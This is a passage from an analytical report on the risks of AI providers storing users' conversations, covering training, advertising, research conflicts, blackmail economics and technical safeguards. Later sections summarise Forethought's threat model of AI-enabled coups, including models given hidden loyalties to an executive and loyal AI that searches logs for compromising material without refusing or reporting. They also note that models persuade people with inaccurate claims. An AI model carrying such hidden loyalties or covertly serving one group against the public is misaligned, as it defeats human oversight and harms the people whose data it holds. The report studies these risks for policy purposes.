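Officials often exaggerate in reports to their superiors, so OpenAI compared the claims with public evidence. It found the campaign's unusual Japanese hashtag on several websites, posted by accounts mostly created in late October. It also found a false obituary of a living dissident, which one report had described, and five fake accounts in another dissident's name, all created on the same day. It could not confirm most of the offline activity. The campaign against Takaichi seems to have had little effect, and none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views.

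OpenAI banned the account and published the findings without naming the user or explaining what first drew its attention to the account. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at the company, said the operation "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports and so revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

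Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, Chinese military researchers used Claude to work on tools for suppressing air defences, the radars and missiles that protect an area from attack. Questions about such a tool can show which defences an army expects to face and which technical problems it has not yet solved. Other cases involved Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

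In the Russian case, Anthropic linked the user to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage group, and identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked or was planning to attack, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also learned which drone technology the group was stealing and how the group rebuilt its software to avoid detection. Because the group used AI to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, some of the victims' secrets may have passed through Claude.

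Both companies chose which cases to publish, and both benefit from looking vigilant. Outsiders can check OpenAI's hashtags but cannot read the conversations behind either report. The cases also come from users who were careless enough to bring secret work to an American company. The Chinese teams reportedly did much of their work with DeepSeek and other models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not see it.

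In these cases the companies were looking for people who had broken their rules. An allied government's trade negotiator breaks no rule by asking ChatGPT to improve a confidential briefing, but an investigator could read that conversation just as easily. Company policy is the main safeguard against staff searching for such conversations or using them as leverage. Anthropic says it shares intelligence from its investigations with authorities "where appropriate", so it decides which governments learn what it has found.

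## How the data changes providers' commercial incentives

A provider can profit from stored conversations without leaking or selling any of them. It can use them to train better models, adapt its replies to each user, choose which advertisements to show and learn what its customers plan to make. Each of these uses gives it a reason to keep more conversations for longer.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all train on chats from personal accounts by default, but differ in how they use those chats for personalisation and advertising.

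| Company | Personalisation | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Draws on past chats and connected apps | Began showing ads on some ChatGPT plans in February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Draws on past chats | None, and a public pledge to keep Claude free of ads |
| Google | Draws on past chats and, with permission, other Google services | Shows ads in AI search results |
| Meta | Adapts content across its services | Uses chats to choose ads, except on certain sensitive subjects |

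### Training

Real requests are valuable training material because they show what people want and how they correct a bad answer. Users benefit from the better model that results, whether or not they contributed. If one of ChatGPT's 900 million users opts out, the next model will be no worse and that user's secrets will be a little safer. Anyone who thinks about it therefore has a reason to opt out, and a company that wants the data has a reason to make sharing the default.

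Anthropic once promised not to train on consumer chats unless a user gave permission, for instance by sending feedback, or its safety systems flagged the chat. On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would train on the chats of all consumers who did not opt out, and it later gave existing users until 8 October to choose. The notice had a large "Accept" button and a smaller training switch that was on by default. Anthropic also began keeping copies of chats used for training for up to five years. It said the data would help it detect scams and improve Claude's coding and reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Meta already trained on consumer chats, so the old promise had presumably become a competitive disadvantage.

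The new terms applied only to chats that users started or resumed after the change, a limit that US law encourages. Since a 2004 case against an education company, the Federal Trade Commission has treated it as unfair to apply a much weaker privacy policy to data a company already holds, unless users agree. In 2021 the commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The commission can act when a company breaks a privacy promise, but it has much less power over a company that announces weaker terms before collecting the data. European law requires a legal basis for each use of personal data and lets people object to some uses, so companies have less freedom to rewrite their terms there.

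### Personalisation and the cost of leaving

Personalisation saves users from having to explain the same job or illness in every chat, and it benefits the provider by making them less likely to leave. Many services let people view and delete individual memories, as Axios notes, but deleting them makes the product less helpful, so few people are likely to do it much.

Suppose the sales director from the first section has spent ten hours over a year teaching ChatGPT about the firm's products and customers, and values an hour at $50. Teaching a rival's chatbot the same things would take another $500 of the director's time. If the rival charged $10 a month less, the director would need more than four years to recover that. OpenAI could also weaken its privacy terms without losing the director, unless the new terms seemed worse than losing the memory.

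Tools for moving data between chatbots reduce this cost. ChatGPT users can download their whole chat history, and in 2026 both Anthropic and Google introduced ways to import memories from a rival's chatbot. If such a tool carried over 80% of what the director had taught ChatGPT, the cost of leaving would fall to $100, which ten months of savings would cover.

The legal right to export is narrower. Under Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can obtain the data they provided in a machine-readable form, but regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred from it. OpenAI could argue that the right covers the director's chats but not ChatGPT's summary of them. This exclusion should matter little, because a rival's model could write a new summary from the chats. At the price Anthropic estimated for Clio in 2024, reading 2,000 conversations would cost about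 $1.

A conversation history is easier to move to a new provider than connected apps, shared projects and habits. But exporting it leaves the original with the old provider, so a director who moves to Claude and forgets to delete the old account has given the same secrets to two companies.

### Advertising

An advertiser will pay more to reach a person who is about to buy. If a debt adviser earns $500 from each new client and one in 1,000 random viewers becomes a client, showing an advertisement to a random viewer is worth 50 cents. If a chatbot can identify people who are asking how to handle their debts, and 4% of them become clients, showing the advertisement to one of them is worth $20. The provider can collect much of the difference without showing the advertiser any chats.

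Advertisers can still learn about the people who respond. If an advertisement appears only to people who have discussed bankruptcy, anyone who clicks on it reveals that to the advertiser. Companies can prevent this by refusing to target ads based on sensitive subjects, but Meta's published list of excluded subjects does not mention debt. According to Axios, Meta's permission to use AI interactions for advertising also covers some interactions through its smart glasses.

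In 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI, but in February 2026 the company began showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users. It says advertisers do not see conversations and cannot influence the replies. It can choose advertisements based on the subject of the chat and, if the user allows it, past chats and memory. That same month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements but said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider.

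A company that sells advertising also benefits from keeping people talking, since a longer chat has room for more advertisements and reveals more about the user. Axios describes how a chatbot could use a person's fears and insecurities to prolong a conversation or sell something, and points out that few rules directly govern this. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, expects that without strong privacy protections "the incentive to monetize that knowledge will be hard to resist".

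Apple's approach suggests that this incentive depends on how a company makes money. Apple mainly sells devices, and it says it cannot see what people send to its own AI servers. The drawback is that Apple has less of a user's history to personalise its answers with.

### The Copenhagen dispute

A provider might also learn from its users what to research. Anthropic faced this suspicion in September 2026, soon after confirming that it had its own biology laboratory.

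On 23 September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the discovery was made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

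One of those systems, which Anthropic named ART, combines a known enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. Nobody knows what ART does, and no experiment has shown that it can edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses, and the team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. They regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished findings with it.

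Mestre kept drafts of his doctoral dissertation on a private Claude account. He also told Anadolu Ajansı, Turkey's state news agency, that Claude could reach parts of the team's Google Drive and its Slack messages (*Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*). Anything Claude fetched from them could have become part of a stored conversation.

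Mestre said he was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. He does not allege that the company deliberately took his work, and he says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that human experts guided the search more than Anthropic's account implies. The agents had a narrow task, and specialists had prepared the data they searched. He would call the result AI-assisted research even if Claude had reached it without his team's help. He has nevertheless stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

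Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The first point does not answer Mestre, whose findings were unpublished.

The statement about training goes further than Anthropic's consumer terms suggest. Those terms have allowed training on chats since autumn 2025, and in the month of the dispute Anthropic told 404 Media that it has people review some users' chats to improve its models. The statements could still be consistent. Anthropic may have meant only the models that ran the search, or it may not count de-identified copies as user transcripts. It may also have had permission to train on chats but not used it.

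The team's first chats about the repeats probably came before the new terms, and the old terms did not allow training on such chats by default. The new terms would cover later chats on a personal account, and older chats that the team resumed, unless Mestre had opted out. It is not publicly known whether he had.

The claim about access is more specific, but Anthropic's announcement describes "a single team" that works on everything from training Claude in biology to laboratory experiments. Barring laboratory staff from the logs would therefore not be enough if their teammates could choose training data drawn from users' chats.

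### What an outsider would need to see

The similarity between the two findings is weak evidence that the Copenhagen chats influenced the search, because both groups could have found the same thing independently. Much of the genetic data behind Mestre's work came from public databases. According to Bot Mutiny, Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". If someone initially saw a 2% chance of influence, and thought influence would make this result four times as likely, the match would raise that chance to only about 7.5%. A copied mistake, or the word "jumbotrons" in an agent's report, would be much stronger evidence, but neither side has reported such evidence.

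Settling the case would take records that mostly belong to Anthropic:

- The training data for the models used in the search would show whether it included the team's chats.
- Access logs for the team's accounts would show whether any employee had opened them.
- The full record of the search, which Bot Mutiny puts at 949 agent sessions, would show what people told the agents and whether the agents could reach users' conversations.
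- The stored chats themselves would show what the team knew and when.

If the team's chats were in neither the training data nor the access logs, and the agents could not reach them, Anthropic would be cleared of using them. Finding the chats in the training data would show that influence was possible, but not that it happened, because a model can learn from a document without repeating any of it. A court could order Anthropic to produce the training data and access logs, or the company could let a neutral expert examine them. Without such a check, neither Mestre nor Anthropic can settle whether the company used the chats.

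Mestre wants providers to ask for explicit consent, clearly separate training data from the data a model uses to answer, and let researchers audit which connected services an agent can open. Such an audit would have given his team its own record.

### Conflicts of interest with business customers

Anthropic now runs its own drug-discovery programme while selling its Claude Science product to drug companies. In R&D World's view, the programme is mainly meant to give Anthropic credibility with those customers. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads the company's life-sciences work, did not say what it would do with a promising drug candidate, which a customer asking Claude about a failed compound might reasonably want to know.

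Providers can use total usage to see which kinds of product are growing, without reading any one company's secrets, and then build competing products. Anthropic, itself a provider, observes that data on real use of AI is "concentrated in a handful of labs". Amazon faced a similar complaint from shops that sell through its website. In 2022, after an EU investigation, it promised not to use their non-public sales data to compete with them.

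Some business secrets also have an immediate market value. A finance department may ask a chatbot to polish an earnings statement a week before publication, or a law firm may upload the terms of a merger. Anyone who read these could profit by trading the companies' shares. The provider could also use business secrets to decide what to charge a customer or which start-up to buy. There is no public evidence that an AI provider has done any of this.

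Banks have had the same conflict for decades, because one department may advise on a secret merger while another trades shares. Since 1988, US law has required brokers to maintain and enforce written policies against misusing inside information. A typical bank keeps its advisers' files away from its traders. Its compliance staff list the companies whose secrets it holds, restrict or monitor trades in their shares, and record who learns about each deal. Regulators can punish a firm for weak safeguards without proving that anybody exploited them. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the trading firm Virtu, alleging that its traders could have opened a database of customers' orders with a widely shared password.

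An AI provider's employee who trades on a customer's confidential upload would probably break insider-trading law, and contracts and trade-secret law restrict the provider itself. But US law does not require an AI provider to have a barrier like a bank's between its conversation logs and the teams that develop products, set prices or make investments. Anthropic's assurance about its biology team describes such a barrier, but a bank would have to show its barrier to an examiner.

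Copying the banks' rules would not be enough. A bank knows which mergers it is advising on, but a provider would have to scan its customers' conversations to find any about a merger. A bank's barrier also mainly has to stop people from talking to each other. At an AI provider, information could cross the barrier through a model trained on customers' conversations, even if no employee read them. Most business contracts ban such training, and that ban is therefore as important as limits on staff access.

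### Why business customers have more protection

Business customers pay for confidentiality and can switch providers. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $30 billion a year. In 2025, about 80% of its revenue came from businesses. If that share still held and business customers cut their spending by a tenth after a betrayal, Anthropic would lose $2.4 billion a year, more than it could expect to earn from most stolen ideas.

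This deterrent weakens as the chance of discovery falls. If customers had a 5% chance of finding out, the expected loss would fall to $120 million a year, and a single good drug candidate could be worth more than that. The Copenhagen dispute suggests that the chance may be low, since a customer who suspects misuse has no way to check. However, employees who know about a betrayal can expose it, and a large one would need many of them to stay silent.

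Large customers can also negotiate. Anthropic worked with business customers on the arrangement that lets them keep prompts and replies on their own servers. Consumers had no comparable influence in 2025, when Anthropic began training on their chats but did not change its business terms.

Consumers get some of the same protection indirectly. A provider that secretly misused private chats would alarm its business customers, who might worry about their own data. Many of those customers also have staff who use personal accounts for work, as Mestre apparently did, so they have a direct interest in consumer terms. But this helps consumers mainly against secret misuse. When a provider openly changes its consumer terms, a business can buy its staff accounts with better terms and has little reason to leave. Someone who asks a free chatbot about a debt can opt out of training or delete the chat, but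 can't negotiate a contract or put pressure on the provider by withholding payment.

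## Whether providers could turn secrets into political power

A regulator drafting rules for AI companies may well use one of their chatbots. The company could then hold a record of the draft, and perhaps details of the regulator's debts or marriage, while billions of dollars depend on the final rules.

A provider could turn stored conversations into political power in four ways. It could blackmail people by threatening to reveal their secrets. It could read what regulators and rivals are planning and act first. It could use what it knows about people to persuade them. It could also benefit without doing anything, if officials avoid opposing a company that may know their secrets.

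None of the lawsuits, leaks and company reports in the earlier sections shows a frontier developer using conversation logs for political leverage, and no such case appears to be public. This is fairly weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a blackmailed official has good reason to keep quiet, and a regulator whose plans leaked might never find out.

### When blackmail would pay

For a company that considers only money, coercion pays if

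p × G > q × L

where p is the chance that the official gives in, G is what the company gains if that happens, q is the chance that someone exposes the threat, and L is the value of the business the company would then lose.

Suppose a provider blackmails a regulator to drop a rule that would cost the company $5 billion, and the threat has a 30% chance of working. The expected gain is $1.5 billion. If exposure would cost the company $200 billion, because customers leave and prosecutors step in, the threat pays only if the chance of exposure is below 0.75%. Now suppose 20 employees have to help find the secret and deliver the threat, each has a 2% chance of exposing the blackmail, and the regulator has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they all decide independently, the chance of exposure is about 40%.

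The table shows what would change this result. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Chance of success | Gain | Chance of exposure | Business lost | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 employees involved | 30% | $5 billion | 40% | $200 billion | $1.5 billion | $80 billion |
| AI does the searching, 2 employees involved | 30% | $5 billion | 14% | $200 billion | $1.5 billion | $28 billion |
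| The same, with a friendly government | 30% | $5 billion | 14% | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 20 employees, company close to decisive superiority | 30% | $2 trillion | 40% | $200 billion | $600 billion | $80 billion |

A model can search logs for compromising material, so fewer employees need to know about the threat. But the official can still report it, so the chance of exposure can't fall below 10% in this example. The provider would still expect to lose far more than it gained by making the threat.

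A friendly government could decline to prosecute the company, keep buying its products and discredit whoever exposed it. The government would have to prevent about 95% of the company's loss from exposure to make the threat worthwhile, which is difficult because foreign customers could still leave. Government support may also not last. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the US military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, yet the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026.

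Fear of losing customers would be least likely to deter a company from exploiting their secrets if it were close to decisive technical superiority, meaning AI so far ahead of everyone else's that rivals and governments could no longer constrain the company. This situation is hypothetical, but removing one obstacle, such as a law that would pause the company's work, might then be worth trillions.

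The inequality treats the company as one decision-maker, but an executive who makes a threat also risks prison, which should deter many people who would gamble with shareholders' money. The inequality also assumes that one official can deliver the result. If three officials must all give in, the chance of success falls from 30% to 2.7%, and the chance that at least one reports the threat rises from 10% to 27%. Blackmail therefore works best on decisions that one person can make alone, such as a president's veto.

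### Learning plans without making a threat

If a company only reads a regulator's plans, the regulator has nothing to report. The closest precedent is Uber's Greyball tool, which the New York Times revealed in 2017. Uber used it to avoid city inspectors who were trying to catch illegal rides. Employees looked for signs that a customer worked for the authorities, such as a credit card from a police credit union or frequent use of the app near government offices. The app then showed those customers cars that did not exist. Uber at first defended the tool, then banned its use against local regulators.

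Uber learned only who the inspectors were, but an AI provider might also learn what they planned to do. If competition officials used personal accounts to test their arguments for breaking up a provider, someone who read the chats could prepare the company's defence months early, or lobby the one minister who had doubts.

This would still be risky for the company. If advance notice of a rule were worth $100 million and exposure would again cost $200 billion, reading the chats would pay only if the chance of exposure were below one in 2,000. Two employees who each had a 2% chance of talking would raise the chance of exposure far above that. The temptation is greater for an executive who expects to avoid blame, or for a company whose customers would not punish it much.

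### Hoover's files and silent deterrence

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972, under eight presidents. He kept sensitive files on politicians and other prominent people in his own office, apart from the bureau's main records. After he died, his secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed a set that she described as personal, but more than 17,000 pages of another set survive. Historians have drawn on those pages and the findings of a Senate investigation in 1975 and 1976 to work out how Hoover used what he knew.

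FBI director J. Edgar Hoover often presented his disclosures to politicians as a service. In February 1962 he told Attorney General Robert Kennedy and a White House aide that Judith Campbell, who had been telephoning the White House, also knew two leading gangsters. In March he had lunch with President John F. Kennedy. Senate investigators found that the last recorded call between Campbell and the White House took place that afternoon. Nobody recorded what Hoover said at lunch, but the president may already have understood what Hoover knew.

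The FBI's best-known attempt at open coercion failed. In 1964 it anonymously sent Martin Luther King Jr. secret recordings of his private life and a letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. King continued his work, and journalists offered damaging material about him generally declined to publish it.

In 1971 Richard Nixon wanted Hoover to leave but hesitated to dismiss him. On a White House recording he worried that Hoover might "pull down the temple with him, including me". Hoover knew about wiretaps that Nixon's administration had ordered on officials and journalists. But the files were only one source of Hoover's power. In her 2022 biography, the historian Beverly Gage also emphasises his public popularity and his usefulness to presidents, several of whom asked him for political intelligence.

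A provider could gain some of this power without reading any logs, if officials believed that it could find something damaging and might use it. Even an honest provider would have trouble reassuring them, because outsiders cannot check who has read what, and the provider's executives decide who gets access. This kind of deterrence also leaves almost nothing to expose, so the inequality does little to discourage it.

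Google's history gives good reason to doubt that the effect would be strong. Google has held the searches and emails of many officials for two decades, yet the US Justice Department sued it in 2020, and in 2024 a judge ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The European Commission has also fined it billions of euros. These cases show that silent deterrence does not stop regulation altogether, but not how many officials decided against bringing a case.

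### Persuasion and personal data

A provider can change people's minds without using anyone's secrets. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation and then rated it again. Software randomly paired them with an AI model, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a neutral subject. Conversations with persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes. The models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

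| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

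In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

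Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation therefore gives a provider little lasting influence, but people talk to chatbots repeatedly.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether personal data made the models more persuasive. They told the models to rely on information, and do not mention participant profiles in the paper's main text. Other experiments have had mixed results. In a 2025 *Science* study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and other co-authors found that personalisation added less than one percentage point to the models' persuasive effect. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found a larger benefit the same year, in debates among 900 people. When GPT-4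 knew six basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, its advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

These experiments used a few facts about each person, but a provider may hold years of private conversations. The LessWrong post *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* argues that more data gives a manipulator a better model of its target. One commenter, who had worked on targeted advertising, replied that most people fit into groups, so a manipulator could use a strategy for the group without knowing much about the individual. The small effect in the *Science* study fits this reply, at least for the general public. The study is weaker evidence about a single minister whose private doubts about a bill are in the logs.

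Logs may be more useful for training a persuasive model than for tailoring its arguments. In the *Science* study, training models specifically for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their new transcripts, partly because transcripts labeled with how much they changed people's opinions could help someone train such a model. A provider has far more conversations, but few include a measure of the user's opinion before and after.

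The researchers also point out that a provider could gain power without reading anyone's logs, by deciding which positions its models will argue for. A subtle bias in the answers given to hundreds of millions of people might therefore be a greater political risk than messages tailored using their secrets.

### Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups

The research organisation Forethought considers a more extreme possibility. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It identifies three risk factors:

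- **Loyalty to one leader.** Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI systems would no longer need their consent.
- **Secret loyalties.** The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. If the armed forces later used those models, they might obey the executive during a crisis.
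- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

The main text of Forethought's paper does not discuss users' stored conversations or blackmail as a source of power. As a safeguard, it recommends that developers log and review how people use powerful models. The idea that users' conversation logs could play a role in the kind of coup it describes is therefore an inference beyond Forethought's argument.

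In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the report's co-author told Filan how a tenth of an army could defeat the rest. Most officers want to be on the winning side, and those who oppose the coup may not know that their colleagues oppose it too. This suggests that a plotter who could read the officers' private conversations would know more about their loyalties than they knew about each other's, and could isolate the likely leaders of any resistance.

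Loyal AI systems would also make the logs easier to misuse. An employee told to search for judges with gambling debts might refuse or call a journalist, but a loyal model would do neither. This lowers the chance of exposure in the inequality by removing the employees who might report the search, while exclusive access to superior AI increases the gain.

The logs would still play a minor part in the most dramatic scenarios, since someone who controls a robot army has little need for a judge's secrets. They would matter more in what Forethought calls backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their power. Such a leader still has to win votes in parliament and overcome hostile judges, and knowing the private weaknesses of legislators and judges would help.

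A company could adopt Forethought's safeguard and still store less of what the public asks its models. The safeguard concerns records of what executives ask their most powerful models, which help others to restrain those executives. The company could keep these records for years under outside supervision, while quickly deleting records of the public's questions because they give executives more power over the public.

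### When a government controls the provider

Hoover worked for the government, so his files are a closer precedent for a state that controls a provider than for a private company. A government could gain control by nationalising a provider, merging AI developers into one national project, or threatening a company until it obeyed. It could then read the conversations of hundreds of millions of people without making a separate legal demand for each user.

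The inequality also offers less protection against a government. A government has no customers who can leave, it can influence whether prosecutors bring a case, and it has police who can act on what it learns. Elections, courts and the press can still make exposure damaging, but a government might use the logs to weaken those institutions.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how much pressure a government can apply. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and that the contract that collapsed was worth $200 million. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says this cost it billions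 of dollars in business, which would be at least ten times the value of the contract.

The courts have split over the case because the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November, according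 to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026).

The dispute was over the uses of Claude, and Reuters mentions no demand for users' conversations. But the dispute weakens a safeguard proposed by Forethought, which wants developers to write limits on abuse into government contracts and points out that a government cannot change those terms on its own. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could punish the company for insisting on them. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warns that the ruling exposes other US companies to the same treatment, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

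The military has also sought an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. This has an innocent explanation, since an army has little use for a model that refuses every question about weapons. But a model trained to refuse very little might also follow an order to search citizens' conversations for the government's critics, when an employee would refuse.

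A provider might have a stronger legal case for refusing to hand over its logs than Anthropic had over its terms of use, at least if the Stored Communications Act's ban on voluntarily giving customers' messages to the government covers chatbots. But its political position could be weaker. Anthropic argued its case in public, with customers and journalists watching. A company that faced a secret demand could not do so, and after seeing how the public dispute hurt Anthropic, it might give in before the public knew about the demand.

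## Technical ways to store less and read less

A provider can't hand over, lose or misuse a conversation that it never held in readable form. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold readable conversations from their ordinary consumer chatbots because they use the text for memory, training and safety checks. Several measures reduce what a provider stores or can read. Deleting logs sooner is cheap but leaves a readable copy for a while. Computing on encrypted text hides the whole conversation from the provider but is far too slow for everyday use.

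### Short retention and zero data retention

If a provider cuts its retention period from 18 months to 30 days, a thief who copies the store once would get about 95% less of each user's history. But a thief who stays in the network for eleven months, as the intruders at the Office of Personnel Management did, can also copy each day's conversations as they arrive. That thief would get about 12 months of material instead of 29, a reduction of only 59%.

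Users also lose their old chats when a provider deletes them early. Early deletion alone does not remove memory summaries or training copies, and it does not override a preservation order.

Under zero data retention, the provider's servers process the prompt, send the reply and discard both. This removes the store of old conversations, but an intruder or a dishonest engineer could still copy a prompt while the server handles it. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI can keep encrypted intermediate results on its graphics processors for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, and the result of a background task stays on disk for about ten minutes. Zero data retention doesn't cover features that depend on stored files or saved conversations, so customers have to keep that material themselves and send it again when the model needs it.

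The contracts also have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and a person checks them. It can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. It may then store and read the conversations its classifiers flag. Anthropic makes exceptions for legal requirements and for fighting misuse, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. A result might show that someone at a law firm asked about explosives, without including the question itself.

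Only businesses that OpenAI has approved can get these terms. They don't apply to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

### Customer-held keys and local models

Some businesses want the provider to store their conversations but want to control who can read them. The provider can encrypt the store with one key, then encrypt that key with a second one that the customer holds, usually through a cloud company. To read an old conversation, the provider's software must then send a request to the customer's key service to decrypt the first key. The customer can monitor these requests and can make the whole store unreadable by refusing them. OpenAI sells this to businesses as Enterprise Key Management, and Anthropic offers eligible customers something similar for the conversations it stores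 from its strongest models.

If conversations are encrypted with a key the customer controls, a thief who steals a backup disk can't read them. But a working chatbot needs old conversations throughout the day, so the key service normally approves requests to decrypt them, and an intruder who controls the provider's live software can make the same requests. A court might also order the provider to use whatever access it still has. A customer that loses its key also loses access to its conversations.

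A user who downloads a model's weights and runs the model on their own machine doesn't need a provider, and prompts never have to leave that machine. The machine's memory limits how large the model can be. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of about 30 billion weights if software compresses each weight to half a byte. With the same compression, a model with a trillion weights would need 500 gigabytes, which means a server with at least seven 80-gigabyte graphics processors.

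If such a server cost $300,000 and lasted four years, the sales director's firm would pay $1,500 a year for each of its 50 employees, before electricity and maintenance. A ministry with 1,000 staff would pay $75 a year for each. The ministry still couldn't run the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on its server, because the companies don't offer them for download.

A local model also makes the owner responsible for security. A machine-tool maker may protect its server less well than OpenAI protects its own, and agents with a search warrant can seize the machine, as they seized Bradley Heppner's documents.

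### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing lets a provider run a large model on its own servers without letting its staff read the conversation. It relies on sealed hardware, remote proof of which software is running, encryption that only this software can undo, and a public log of approved software.

Sealed hardware is a processor with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose data it encrypts before writing it to memory. The key stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the server's memory gets only encrypted data. Large models mostly run on graphics processors, so the protected area has to extend to them over an encrypted connection.

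The user's phone has no direct access to what is happening on the server, so it uses a procedure called attestation to check the server's software. When the server starts, its processor computes a hash, a short code derived from the software it loads. Changing a single character of the software changes the hash completely. The processor then signs the hash with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The phone checks the signature to verify exactly which program is running and that the hardware is genuine.

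The program inside the protected area also creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the protected area, can decrypt it. The signed report includes a hash of the public key, so the phone can check that only that program will be able to decrypt its prompt. The phone also sends a random number that must appear in the report, which stops an attacker from passing off an old report as new.

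Attestation shows which program is running, but that program could still copy every conversation to another server. The provider therefore lists the hash of each approved version in a public log that nobody can edit without detection, and lets researchers examine the programs. Phones refuse to connect to unlisted software. A provider could still write a version that spies on users, but it would have to list that version publicly and risk researchers discovering the spying.

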